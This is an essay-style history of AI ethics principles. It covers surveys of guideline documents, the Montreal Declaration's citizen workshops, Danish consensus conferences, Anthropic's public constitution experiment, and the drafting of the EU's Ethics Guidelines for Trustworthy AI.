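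The four principles of bioethics don't mention patients or drugs, so writers on AI could apply them to users without rewording them. The Charter on Robotics did so in 2017. AI4People, a European group of experts, added a fifth principle on explaining AI decisions in 2018, and the European Commission's expert group on AI adopted a similar set a year later. The principles were easier to copy than the arrangements that support them in medicine, such as committees that can refuse permission for an experiment.

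### What three surveys counted

By 2019 there were enough documents for researchers to compare. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched four online collections, followed up six Google searches and checked the references of everything they found. They stopped in April 2019 with 84 documents, 88 percent of them from after 2016. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, limited his comparison to 21 documents that had been influential internationally. Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a report from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared 36 prominent documents.

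| Survey | What counted | Most common | Least common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Any passage expressing an ethical principle, grouped under 11 headings | Transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence and responsibility (60 each) | Sustainability (14), dignity (13), solidarity (6) |
| Fjeld and colleagues, 36 documents | Principles grouped under eight themes | Fairness (all 36), then privacy and accountability | Human control and the promotion of human values (each in about two thirds) |
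| Hagendorff, 21 documents | Issues that the authors discussed in at least a paragraph, except in very short texts | Privacy, accountability and fairness (17 each) | Protection of whistleblowers (2), hidden social and ecological costs (1) |

The three surveys agree on fairness and accountability, but they covered many of the same documents, so their findings are not independent. The choice of documents also affects the results. Privacy appears in 56 percent of the documents Jobin and colleagues surveyed and 81 percent of Hagendorff's. A later version of Hagendorff's study, which covered 22 documents, had nearly the same figures as the first, with privacy and fairness at 82 percent and accountability at 77 percent, according to the summary in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022).

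The coding method can also make medical ethics look more influential than it was. Jobin and colleagues worked in a health ethics laboratory in Zurich and took their headings partly from the ethics literature. They filed "safety", "security" and "precaution" under non-maleficence, a word few engineers would use. A company that promised secure software would therefore count as endorsing one of Beauchamp and Childress's principles.

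The documents came mainly from rich countries. The United States produced 20 and the United Kingdom 14, while none came from an individual African or South American country. Companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. Three of the documents have already appeared in this history: the British principles of robotics, the Rathenau Institute's report on human rights and the European Parliament's resolution. Technology assessment and British research policy were therefore a small part of the wave of AI principles.

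Each survey also found gaps. Hagendorff notes that almost no guidelines cover the low-paid workers who label data, the energy AI uses, or industry's funding of university research. He suggests that the most popular values are those with a technical remedy, since programmers can measure bias or add noise to protect personal data. This is plausible, though privacy and discrimination were also already subjects of law, which would make them obvious choices for any committee. The Asilomar principles, one of his 21 texts, name existential threats, so he is wrong that no guideline covers them.

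The best-known professional, intergovernmental and corporate texts differ enormously in length. *Ethically Aligned Design*, which the engineers' association IEEE published in drafts from 2016 and as a first edition in 2019, runs to more than 100,000 words. The OECD's 2019 recommendation, adopted by its member governments, has about 3,200, and Hagendorff counted 75 in Microsoft's principles. Alan Winfield, who helped write the British robotics rules, chaired the IEEE's working group on a transparency standard. Two companies promised to limit their own conduct. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. Google published its principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a military project called Maven, and listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons. It removed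 that list in February 2025.

### RRI's methods in the documents

RRI shares most of these values but also calls for anticipation, public involvement and a willingness to change course. The surveys were not designed to look for these methods, and their headings tend to make them hard to see. Jobin and colleagues counted "inclusion" under fairness and "prevention" under non-maleficence. Fjeld and colleagues came closer to capturing them with a theme called professional responsibility, which includes working with many stakeholders and considering long-term effects.

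Jobin and colleagues' references allow a rough count of public involvement. They cite 13 documents that recommend including civil society or other stakeholders to promote justice, six that recommend interaction with stakeholders and the public to improve transparency, and six that link transparency to dialogue, participation or democracy. One document appears twice, so the total is 24, or 29 percent of the documents they reviewed, compared with 87 percent that mention transparency. Even 29 percent overstates public involvement, since a "stakeholder" can be another company. Using a stricter standard, Hagendorff found only one text, the Montreal Declaration, that dealt with democratic control and political deliberation. That declaration is not among the 13 cited on justice, although citizens took part in workshops for it, so a count of what documents recommend can miss how they were written.

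Anticipation is more common, if risk assessment counts as anticipation. The Asilomar principles call for planning in proportion to a risk's expected impact, and many other documents recommend tests, audits and monitoring. But auditors usually check whether a finished system works as intended, whereas the British framework calls on researchers to imagine a system's uses and question its purpose.

Provisions for changing course are the hardest to find in these documents. Jobin and colleagues record calls for appeal, redress and remedy, which would let a rejected loan applicant, for example, challenge the decision. None of their headings covers redirecting or abandoning a project. Under the Asilomar principles, humans should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI, but no principle specifies who could stop a laboratory from building a system.

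### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

If AI ethics borrowed its principles from medicine, it is fair to ask why they worked there. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, identifies four conditions that AI development lacks:

- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. A company's main duty is to its shareholders, and the people its software affects may not even be its customers.
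- Medicine has centuries of professional history. The American Medical Association's code dates from 1847 and has grown with each new technology and scandal. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable account of what a good developer does.
- Hospitals have tested ways of turning principles into practice, including ethics committees, policies and precedents. A developer told to be "fair" must choose between meanings of fairness that conflict.
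- Medicine has accountability mechanisms, such as licensing, that can punish a negligent doctor. A programmer does not need a licence.

Agreement on an AI ethics principle does not extend to the rules that people derive from it. Jobin and colleagues note that correcting bias may require larger and more varied collections of personal data, while protecting privacy may require giving people more power to withhold their data. A company can endorse both principles and still have no guidance on which should prevail. Mittelstadt concludes that consensus on broad principles can hide deep disagreement.

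Medicine also faces commercial pressure, since hospitals have budgets and companies develop most drugs. Mittelstadt anticipates this objection and answers that strict regulation limits how far they can sacrifice patients to profit. The objection therefore supports his argument, because it shows that the difference between medicine and AI lies in the law. He also allows that AI ethics would have succeeded if it led to regulation with clear duties towards users. The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly does this by imposing legal duties on the makers of high-risk systems, but it does not make developers answerable to users as doctors are to patients.

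Seger (2022), in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*, gives up the claim that principles are a good starting point for detailed rules. She argues that their main value is cultural, because they influence what people in the field regard as normal or important. This may well be true, and the protests at Google suggest that developers have moral expectations of their employers. But her claim is hard to test and, if true, makes principles much less useful to anyone who wants to know what to build.

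Another response is to supply the missing institutions. A year before Mittelstadt's article, *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018) set out a route from ethical principles through standards to regulation that included responsible research and innovation (RRI) and public engagement. The paper explicitly links RRI to AI ethics, and RRI provides the process for applying principles that the principles themselves lack.

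### An experiment on a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and intends it as a basis for decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects the decisions people make. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine joining a company as lead developer. Half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

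Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Most came from problems that developers had described online, such as how much user data to collect. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. In the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. The researchers also checked whether students had opened the full text or spent at least thirty seconds on the company description, and excluding the two who had done neither did not change the result.

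Hagendorff cites the study as evidence that codes have almost no effect, but that conclusion is too strong. The groups were small, so the test could miss a moderate effect. In the dilemma about user data, 8 of the 29 students with the code chose the first option, against 15 of the 34 without it, and even this gap was not statistically significant. Some dilemmas were too easy to reveal a difference. In one, only one student would have copied confidential data to a personal drive to work at home. The comparison group had also been told that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured what the code's text added to a general reminder. McNamara and colleagues note that studies in other fields have had mixed results, and that several found people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code.

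Still, the experiment resembled the situation of an engineer whose employer publishes principles and does nothing else. It did not test codes backed by training, a committee or the threat of dismissal, the supports Mittelstadt found in medicine.

Another result bears on his argument about professional history. Nineteen students mentioned recognising the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would have written the cheating software. The students who did not mention it were significantly more likely to be willing. The researchers suggest that examples of real harm may influence developers more than a code does. Knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, so the students who followed such news may have been more careful to begin with. But medicine also revised its rules after specific disasters, and new doctors learn about Tuskegee along with the principles that came out of it.

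## The Montreal Declaration and its citizen workshops

Few sets of AI principles came out of discussions with the public. The best-known exception is the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI. Université de Montréal published a first draft in November 2017, held public discussions of it in libraries, museums and classrooms, and launched a longer version in December 2018. This kind of public involvement was already established in technology assessment. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised Denmark's parliament, had been running panels of lay citizens since 1987.

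### How a consensus conference works

The Danish consensus conference adapted an American format. According to Guston (1998), in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel*, the US National Institutes of Health began holding conferences in 1977 at which experts settled medical controversies, the first of them over breast cancer screening. The Danes replaced the experts on the panel with lay people and extended the format to technology in general. The Board's own description, which the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference* reproduces, sets out the steps:

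1. The Board invites, for example, 1,000 randomly selected adults to take part. From those who reply it chooses 14, mixing ages, sexes, education, occupations and regions.
2. The 14 read about the topic and spend two weekends together. They write the questions for the conference and help choose the experts who will answer them.
3. On the first public day, 12 to 15 experts give talks that address the panel's questions.
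4. On the second day the panel questions individual experts, and the audience can join in. The panel then writes its report, working late into the evening to find wording that every member accepts.
5. On the third day the panel presents the report to the experts, the audience and the press. The experts may correct factual errors but cannot change the panel's opinions. The Board sends the report to members of parliament.

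The second step gives the panel much of its independence, because an organiser who writes the questions and picks the witnesses can decide much of the outcome in advance. A panel can also reach a more precise position than a vote for or against. Sclove (2010) reports in *Reinventing Technology Assessment* that members of a 1992 panel on genetically engineered animals feared that patents would encourage people to treat animals as objects, but saw no appreciable ecological danger in keeping modified cows in fenced fields.

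### What the conferences changed

The Board held 22 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2002, on subjects that included electronic identity cards and electronic surveillance. By 1995 about 35 percent of Danes had heard of the conferences. Sclove credits the late-1980s conferences with influencing three decisions of the Danish parliament. Parliament limited the use of genetic tests in hiring and insurance, kept genetically modified animals out of the first national biotechnology programme, and banned food irradiation except for dry spices. Sclove has campaigned for the method since the 1990s, and his claim does not show that parliament would have voted otherwise without the conferences. But the Board also cites the restriction on genetic testing as an example of new regulation that followed a conference.

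For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (1998), Joss surveyed and interviewed members of the Danish parliament. He concluded that participation can help a parliament do its work but cannot replace its decisions.

Nobody was waiting for the report of the first American conference on the Danish model. In April 1997, fifteen people from the Boston area met at Tufts University to discuss telecommunications and the future of democracy. The organisers had telephoned about 1,000 random numbers and found 125 possible participants. They chose nine of them for the panel and recruited the other six panellists through posters and community groups, to get a better mix of age, race, education and experience with computers. The panel heard sixteen experts and produced a four-page statement. The conference cost about $64,000.

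Guston, who later wrote the standard account of anticipatory governance, evaluated the panel with his students. Seven to nine months afterwards, they interviewed 37 people, including 14 of the 15 panellists. None of them could name a law, regulation or budget that the panel had changed. Congress had already passed its main telecommunications act, the panel had chosen to avoid the issues officials were still considering, and its topic was too broad to guide a specific decision. No public body had asked for the report either. The conference had started as a demonstration, so the organisers had not expected much influence, though several participants regretted that it had so little.

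The effects on the panellists were clearer. Nine of the 14 said they had learned "some" or "a lot" about telecommunications, and all 14 had followed the subject since. Twelve thought such panels could help rebuild trust between citizens and government, although some added that this depended on officials listening. Only four felt better able to influence public decisions. These are the panellists' own impressions, and Guston had no comparison group, but the gap between the number who reported learning and the number who felt more influential is wide enough to be believable.

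### Fifteen workshops

Specialists in ethics, law, public policy and AI wrote the first draft of the Montreal Declaration, which proposed seven values. The university announced them on 3 November 2017, at the end of a conference on the socially responsible development of AI. Each value came with a one-sentence principle. The principle for well-being, for example, was that AI should ultimately promote the well-being of all sentient creatures.

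Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* reports that more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders took part in 15 deliberation workshops over three months. In a session, the organisers first explained what AI is and what they expected of the participants. Groups of five to eight people, each with a facilitator, then discussed a story set in 2025 in one of five fields: education, health, smart cities, justice and work. Finally, they proposed recommendations for using AI responsibly in Quebec.

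The organisers mostly held events in public places or with existing groups. Unlike the Danish Board, they did not recruit a panel by random invitation. Université de Montréal's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* lists 14 events from February to April 2018. Eight were "citizen cafés" in public libraries, and two took place in an undergraduate course on ethics and security. The others were a discussion at a Haitian community centre and larger workshops at a winter school, an arts venue and a museum. Sessions that autumn included one with about 50 trade unionists and another in Paris. People could also comment online, and a local AI ethics group held its own working sessions on the draft, which it advertised in Meetup's *AI Ethics*.

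The Montreal process involved far more people than a consensus conference but required much less of each. Most events lasted a single day. Participants discussed stories that the organisers had written, and a team of academics wrote the final text. In Danish consensus conferences, the citizens wrote the report themselves, and experts could correct only factual errors.

### From a classroom to a clause

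One of the education stories takes place in an elementary school class in 2025. AlterEgo, an AI that assists the teacher, can detect children with learning disabilities and recommend ways of teaching them.

The group at one table asked how long the school had been collecting data on the pupils and who could see it. They wondered whether a child would have to live with "his profile" for the rest of his schooling, and they saw a real risk of discrimination. They proposed training in digital literacy, which they considered crucial, so that teachers, parents and pupils would all understand the consequences of using such data.

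Both ideas have counterparts in the final text, Université de Montréal's *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*. A clause under respect for autonomy calls for teaching digital skills and critical thinking. Another, under diversity, states that AI must not lock people into a user profile or fix their personal identity, "especially in fields such as education, justice, or business". The first could have come from the draft, which already had a principle on knowledge and critical thinking. The second is closer to what participants at the table said, and two of the three fields it names were also workshop themes. But experts were already warning about profiling, and the Declaration does not credit clauses to particular groups, so the connection is likely but undocumented.

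Other proposals could not become clauses. A group discussing a smart refrigerator that reports a couple's diet to their health insurer wanted Quebec to overhaul its Consumer Protection Act, which only a legislature could do. The nearest clauses reflect the group's worry. They forbid using surveillance or incentives to impose a lifestyle on people, and require that access to a service not depend on giving up control of personal data.

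### Draft and final text

The final Declaration has ten principles and about sixty clauses. The table pairs each value in the draft with the nearest principle in the final text.

| Draft, November 2017 | Final text, December 2018 | What the final text includes |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Well-being | AI should not add to stress or to a sense of being harassed by one's devices |
| Autonomy | Respect for autonomy | No imposing a lifestyle; no imitation of humans that could cause confusion |
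| Knowledge | No separate principle | Critical thinking and protection from propaganda, now under autonomy |
| Privacy | Protection of privacy and intimacy | Spaces free of surveillance; a right to disconnect |
| Justice | Equity; diversity and inclusion | Decent working conditions from mining to recycling; diverse development teams |
| Democracy | Democratic participation | Authorities can inspect code; citizens can deliberate on the aims and limits of important public systems |
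| Responsibility | Responsibility; prudence | Humans take the final decision where time permits; developers anticipate harm and test before sale |
| None | Solidarity | AI should not replace people in duties that need good human relationships |
| None | Sustainable development | Energy efficiency, less electronic waste, protection of ecosystems |

Solidarity and sustainable development are the clearest additions. They were among the rarest values in Jobin and colleagues' survey, so the drafting team probably did not add them just to match other guidelines. Prudence is also new as a heading, and its requirement to anticipate adverse consequences "as far as possible" resembles the first dimension of responsible innovation.

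It is harder to say how much of this the citizens changed. The university says deliberation "enriched" the text, but the team also drew on online surveys, written proposals, consultations with experts and a review of other organisations' principles. The workshops most plausibly contributed where a clause addresses a situation from one of the stories, as the clause about patients' relationships with family and care staff does. One group had discussed Vigilo, a robot that looks after an elderly woman with dementia at home and lets her family check everything she says to it. The group asked whether she really wanted her relatives to know all of it, and whether the robot relieved them and her doctors of responsibility.

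Some clauses conflict. One says AI research should remain open to all, while another says it is prudent to restrict access to an algorithm whose misuse is likely and would endanger the public. According to the preamble, readers should interpret the principles coherently and in context, so whoever applies them has to resolve the conflict.

### Links to technology assessment and responsible innovation

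Neither the Declaration nor the university's web account of its method mentions consensus conferences, technology assessment or RRI as a model. The workshops used lay deliberation, as the Danish conferences did, and scenarios, as anticipatory governance does, but these two sources don't show that the method came from either. It may have come from within the university, where Christophe Abrassart, who led the workshops, was a professor of design and co-directed a laboratory on the future of cities.

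At least one member of the drafting team, however, had worked in the older tradition of responsible innovation, although the text does not state what she took from it. Pascale Lehoux, who helped lead the analysis of the workshops, held the university's chair on responsible innovation in health. *Anticipatory governance and moral imagination*, which she co-wrote, describes a study in which 57 people discussed fictional treatments for people at genetic risk with the help of videos and online scenarios. Participants challenged the scenarios, extended them and put themselves in the characters' places, much as the AlterEgo table did. In 2020 Lehoux was directing a research programme on responsible innovation in health, and *Peut-on innover de façon responsable en temps de pandémie?* (Lehoux, Alami and colleagues, 2020) applied that approach to the use of AI against Covid-19. Another member of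 the drafting team, the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, chaired Quebec's commission on ethics in science and technology.

### Who took it up

By November 2021, 2,369 citizens and 198 organisations had signed the Declaration, according to Abitbol (2021). Signing creates no legal duty. The university launched the text with recommendations that included a body for citizen scrutiny of AI and a system of audits. In the launch release, *Developing AI in a responsible way* (2018), Quebec's chief scientist, Rémi Quirion, praised the Declaration and pointed to a new international observatory on the social effects of AI, which Quebec's research funds were supporting. The observatory, now called Obvia, has carried on the method. It published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by Dilhac, Mai and Mörch that helps communities organise their own discussions of AI. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher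 who led the drafting, also presented the Declaration to a Canadian parliamentary committee (proceedings on openparliament.ca).

An earlier version of the Declaration also influenced other principles. AI4People, the European expert group, used it as one of six source documents, working from the wording that was public on 1 May 2018, six weeks before the university released the results of the workshops. AI4People therefore brought the experts' draft into the European discussion without the citizens' additions.

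The Declaration's effect on law is harder to find. A member of the drafting group wrote in Robohub's *The Montréal Declaration* that the principles should form the basis of new rules and laws. The Canadian government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022, but the bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The bill dealt with some of the same concerns as the Declaration, such as harm and biased results, but these were common to most documents of the time.

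### Objections and replies

The participants selected themselves. People who spend a Saturday afternoon at a library discussing algorithms are probably more interested in the subject than most, and the more than 500 participants included experts and stakeholders. The university nevertheless said it wanted recommendations with "strong democratic legitimacy", and it claimed in its launch release to have rallied "all of civil society". Those claims go beyond what open workshops can support.

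Consensus conferences have a milder version of the same problem. The Danish panels consisted of people who had answered an invitation, and the American organisers admitted that their selection probably favoured civic-minded candidates. Random invitations let an organiser correct for age, education or region, which is impossible when anyone can walk in. The Montreal team could reply that it went to places a posted invitation might not reach, such as the Haitian centre, and that its aim was to collect arguments. A volunteer's argument about AlterEgo can be as good as anyone else's, but it doesn't show how many other people would agree. Open online consultations, such as the later one on the EU's ethics guidelines, have the same weakness.

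The host, Université de Montréal, also had reason to want the public to trust AI. It was one of the world's main centres of AI research, and in 2016 the federal government had awarded it 93.6 million Canadian dollars for IVADO, an institute for data science. The drafting team included Yoshua Bengio, the scientific director of IVADO and of the AI institute Mila; two other people from IVADO; and Joëlle Pineau, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal.

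The text gives this objection some support. Under one clause, if a reliable system causes harm while people are using it as intended, it is "not reasonable to place blame" on its developers or users. A year earlier, the European Parliament had asked whether manufacturers should pay for damage even without fault. The Montreal clause would be a poor starting point for such a rule, although blame and compensation are separate questions. Other clauses are much less favourable to the industry. Some require companies to open their code to the authorities, report faults to those affected and pass strict tests before selling a system, and another treats users' online activity as labour that creates value. A text written only to reassure the public would probably have left these out.

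The declaration's lack of binding force is the hardest objection to answer. The organisers replied that its principles were meant to prepare the ground for laws, which is fair for a first document. However, as in Boston, no one with authority over AI had agreed in advance to act on the citizens' proposals. The British balloon workshops were much smaller, but a review panel was already in place to consider their results.

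### A public constitution for a chatbot

Public deliberation on AI has since become more common. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (2025) draws on cases from Paris, Canada, Taiwan, Singapore and the United States to argue that elections alone no longer give citizens enough say over such technologies. Many exercises still have no actual decision to influence. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, researchers convened a representative jury of Brussels residents to consider an AI system that would ration electricity during a shortage. They used speculative fiction and AI-generated images to help the jurors picture it. The system was imaginary, so the jury could not alter a design or stop a purchase.

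A 2023 experiment by the American company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, did reach a product. Anthropic trains its AI model, Claude, partly on a "constitution", a set of written principles that the model learns to use in judging its own answers. The two organisations asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, what the principles should be. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to contribute more than 1,100 short statements and cast about 38,000 votes on them. Researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own, but it put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

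The researchers then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on the company's. The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and people who tried them rated them equally helpful and harmless. On a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability and physical appearance. The Montreal process lacked a comparison like this, which isolates the effect of the public's input on the system.

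In March 2024 Anthropic announced that it had added a principle from the exercise, on respect for the rights of disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. This meets the standard of effect, since the company changed a document it used to train a released system and named the public exercise as the source. However, the exercise involved less deliberation than a consensus conference. Participants did not meet, question experts or write a report together, and most spent their time voting on statements written by others. Anthropic decided what to adopt, and the disability principle is the only one it announced.

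## How the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI were written

AI4People, the European group that drew on the first draft of the Montreal Declaration, had most of its influence through the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG). The European Commission set up the AI HLEG in June 2018 with 52 members from universities, companies, public agencies and civil society. It asked them for ethics guidelines and, separately, for recommendations on policy and investment.

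On 8 April 2019, the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which are not legally binding. Under the Guidelines, trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust (European Commission, 2019). The Guidelines set out four principles, derive seven requirements from them, and end with questions for developers to ask about their own systems.

If RRI shaped any set of AI principles, it should have shaped the EU guidelines, because the same Commission had promoted RRI throughout Horizon 2020. The drafting is also well documented. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is an inside account by Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group that drafted the guidelines for the Commission.

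### Two people who had worked on RRI

Robert Madelin and Jeroen van den Hoven connect RRI to the Guidelines, although neither was a member of the group that wrote them.

According to Owen and colleagues, Madelin supported including RRI as a cross-cutting issue in Horizon 2020 when he headed DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department. By 2018 he had left the Commission. He and twelve others wrote AI4People's framework, which came out that year. His former department set up the AI HLEG.

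The philosopher Luciano Floridi of the University of Oxford led AI4People. He and his colleagues collected principles from six documents, among them the Asilomar principles, the Montreal draft and a report by a committee of the British House of Lords, and grouped them under the four principles of medical ethics. They added a fifth, explicability, meaning that people should be able to understand how a system works and who is answerable for it. None of the six documents came from RRI. Madelin's involvement is a documented link between the two efforts, but there is no sign that he brought RRI's methods with him.

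Four of AI4People's authors also sat on the AI HLEG: Floridi, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Raja Chatila, a roboticist who represented the IEEE's ethics initiative. Through them, AI4People had a much more direct route into the Guidelines than RRI did.

Van den Hoven, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, had the stronger connection to RRI. He chaired the expert group that wrote the Commission's 2013 paper on options for RRI, and Owen and colleagues cite his work on building values such as privacy into technology when they describe RRI's foundations. He also belonged to the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), an independent body that advises the Commission's president. According to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he was the sole rapporteur for the EGE's March 2018 statement on AI.

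The statement proposed nine principles based on the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also called for a wide and inclusive public dialogue about "the values around which we want to organise society". This second proposal is much closer to RRI than a list of principles, because it would have let the public discuss what AI is for.

The Commission took up the principles more fully than it took up the dialogue. Its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* said that the new guidelines would build on the work of the EGE and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. Van den Hoven attended the AI HLEG's first meeting, where the EGE's rapporteur presented the statement, which Smuha calls the group's first theoretical input. The dialogue became an online platform called the European AI Alliance and a consultation on a draft that experts had already written.

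### Nine meetings in nine months

The Commission had planned for a group of up to 30 members to draft the guidelines by the summer of 2018. It appointed 52, and the draft came out in December. Smuha reports that many people criticised the timetable, including members of the group, who had to prepare the policy recommendations in the same period.

The European Commission's record of the first meeting, *The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018), lists 44 members as present on 27 June. Floridi was among those who sent apologies. An official from the office of the commissioner for digital policy told the members there was "no time to lose". They then split into four groups to rank possible themes and principles, starting from a list the organisers had supplied.

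They wanted the guidelines to be simple and practical, and one person suggested that the instructions might fit on one A4 sheet. They agreed not to repeat what data protection law already required, and they felt strongly that humans should keep control of AI. Some raised concerns about particular uses, such as military systems.

Philip Boucher of STOA, the European Parliament's technology assessment body, also attended as an observer, along with people from the OECD and the World Bank. Under the Commission's rules, observers could speak if the chair allowed it but could not vote or help formulate the group's advice. His attendance is therefore a documented but weak link between parliamentary technology assessment and the guidelines.

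The group met nine times before it finished the Guidelines in March 2019. Its rules called for decisions by consensus, which was difficult because members did not always share a vocabulary. Smuha mentions that computer scientists and ethicists mean different things by "bias". Sabine Köszegi, a member from the Technical University of Vienna, described the discussions as intense, difficult and at times emotional.

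The group argued longest over whether to list artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that could learn any intellectual task a human can, among the risks. The argument lasted until the final hour of the final meeting. One member, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had long worked on this question.

### From nine principles to seven requirements

The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) cites the EGE's nine principles and adopts all five of AI4People's, stating that AI4People had proposed and justified them. The table pairs the EGE's principles with their nearest equivalents in AI4People's framework and the final Guidelines. The pairings are approximate because most of the final Guidelines' requirements serve more than one principle.

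| EGE statement, March 2018 | AI4People, 2018 | Guidelines, April 2019: principle | Guidelines, April 2019: requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy | Respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
| Security, safety, bodily and mental integrity; data protection and privacy | Non-maleficence | Prevention of harm | Technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance |
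| Justice, equity and solidarity | Justice | Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Responsibility; rule of law and accountability | Explicability | Explicability | Transparency; accountability |
| Human dignity; democracy; sustainability | Beneficence | None | Societal and environmental wellbeing |

The draft had ten requirements. The group reduced them to six by merging related ones, such as robustness with safety, and privacy with data governance. It then added a requirement for societal and environmental wellbeing.

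The most important principle dropped from the draft was beneficence, the principle that AI should do good. Smuha names it as one of the most controversial points, and says that on such points members often did not divide by type of organisation. She does not explain why the group dropped it. The draft defined it broadly enough to include "wealth maximization" as well as fairness and peace, so it may have seemed too vague to be useful. But it was also the closest principle to the "societal desirability" in von Schomberg's definition of RRI. The final Guidelines cover some of this under wellbeing, but as one of seven requirements for a system that somebody has already decided to build.

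One method did come from researchers associated with responsible innovation. In a footnote to the draft, the group said it drew on a framework by Ibo van de Poel, a colleague of van den Hoven's at Delft, for translating values into design requirements. The designer first specifies what a value means in a particular setting and then works out what the system must do to respect it. In the draft's example, respect for human dignity leads to the principle of autonomy, because people of equal worth should make their own choices. Autonomy calls for informed consent, so the developer has to give people enough information to decide whether to use the system.

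This is the clearest sign that the Guidelines drew on that tradition for a technique as well as for people. But the technique is for building a value into a product, and it does not require anyone outside the design team to take part.

### RRI's vocabulary in the draft

The December draft does not mention RRI, responsible innovation or technology assessment, or use the words "anticipation", "reflexivity" and "responsiveness". "Foresight" appears in the title of the opening chapter, but the chapter does not deal with scenarios or possible futures. "Responsible" occurs mostly in its everyday sense, as in who is responsible for a system, and in the phrase "responsible competitiveness".

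Some of RRI's ideas appear in the guidelines under other names. The group told developers to evaluate the possible effects of AI in advance, paying particular attention to children, people with disabilities, minorities, and situations where one side has more power, as employers do over employees. This is a form of what RRI calls anticipation, although it is mostly about harm to rights.

Of the elements of responsible research and innovation, inclusion is the most prominent in the draft. The group recommended involving stakeholders in design and including vulnerable groups in the process. But the panels it described as models consist of lawyers, engineers, ethicists and representatives of customers and employees, and the draft contains nothing like a consensus conference.

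The draft shows little reflexivity. It starts from the premise that, on the whole, the benefits of AI outweigh its risks. The group asked developers to make clear who may benefit from a product, but not to question whether it is worth making. Larsson (2021), in *AI in the EU*, noticed a similar gap in the group's definition of AI, which describes the research field as machine learning, machine reasoning and robotics and leaves out the humanities and social sciences. Yet the Guidelines deal largely with ethical, legal and social questions. Anticipatory governance, by contrast, depends on bringing social scientists into technical research.

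The group came closest to responsiveness after the consultation, when it added a section on conflicts between principles. For example, developers of software to detect welfare fraud might be able to make its results fair only by collecting information about ethnicity and health that claimants have good reason to withhold. Under the final Guidelines, the developers should look for an acceptable balance between fairness and privacy, and if there is none, the system "should not proceed in that form".

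That sentence goes further than most AI principles, but it doesn't name anyone who could enforce it. The people who decide whether a balance is acceptable will usually be the people who want the system.

The Guidelines and RRI are also both based on the EU's treaties and Charter. But this proves little, since the Commission had told the AI HLEG from the start to consider the Charter, and EU advisory bodies commonly refer to it.

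### What the public could comment on

Casiraghi writes that outsiders could revise only the last part of the Guidelines, the assessment list, and that the principles and requirements "were not open to consultation". Smuha describes a six-week consultation on the whole draft. The documents show that the two accounts describe different stages.

Casiraghi's complaint concerns the pilot of the assessment list, which began in June 2019. He is right about that stage, because the group had already settled the first two parts. He does not mention the earlier consultation on the draft of December 2018. The group invited comments on that whole draft and asked specific questions about controversial uses of AI in the first chapter, methods in the second and the assessment list in the third. It did not specifically ask whether it had chosen the right five principles, but anyone who objected to them could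 say so.

When the draft came out, Research Professional News (2018) reported that the consultation would close on 18 January, but it ended on 1 February, with more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The group also met representatives of the member states in January and later published a summary of the comments and its responses.

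Smuha attributes several changes to the comments:

- The group added the section on conflicts between principles.
- It gave more weight to the fact that ethical problems depend on where and how people use a system.
- It dropped the aim of trustworthy AI "made in Europe", because commenters thought the framework should apply to any AI that people use in Europe, wherever its makers are based.
- It separated legal duties from ethical ones. The draft had put respect for rights, regulation and ethical principles together in one component of trustworthy AI and technical robustness in the other. The final version has three components, with the law on its own.

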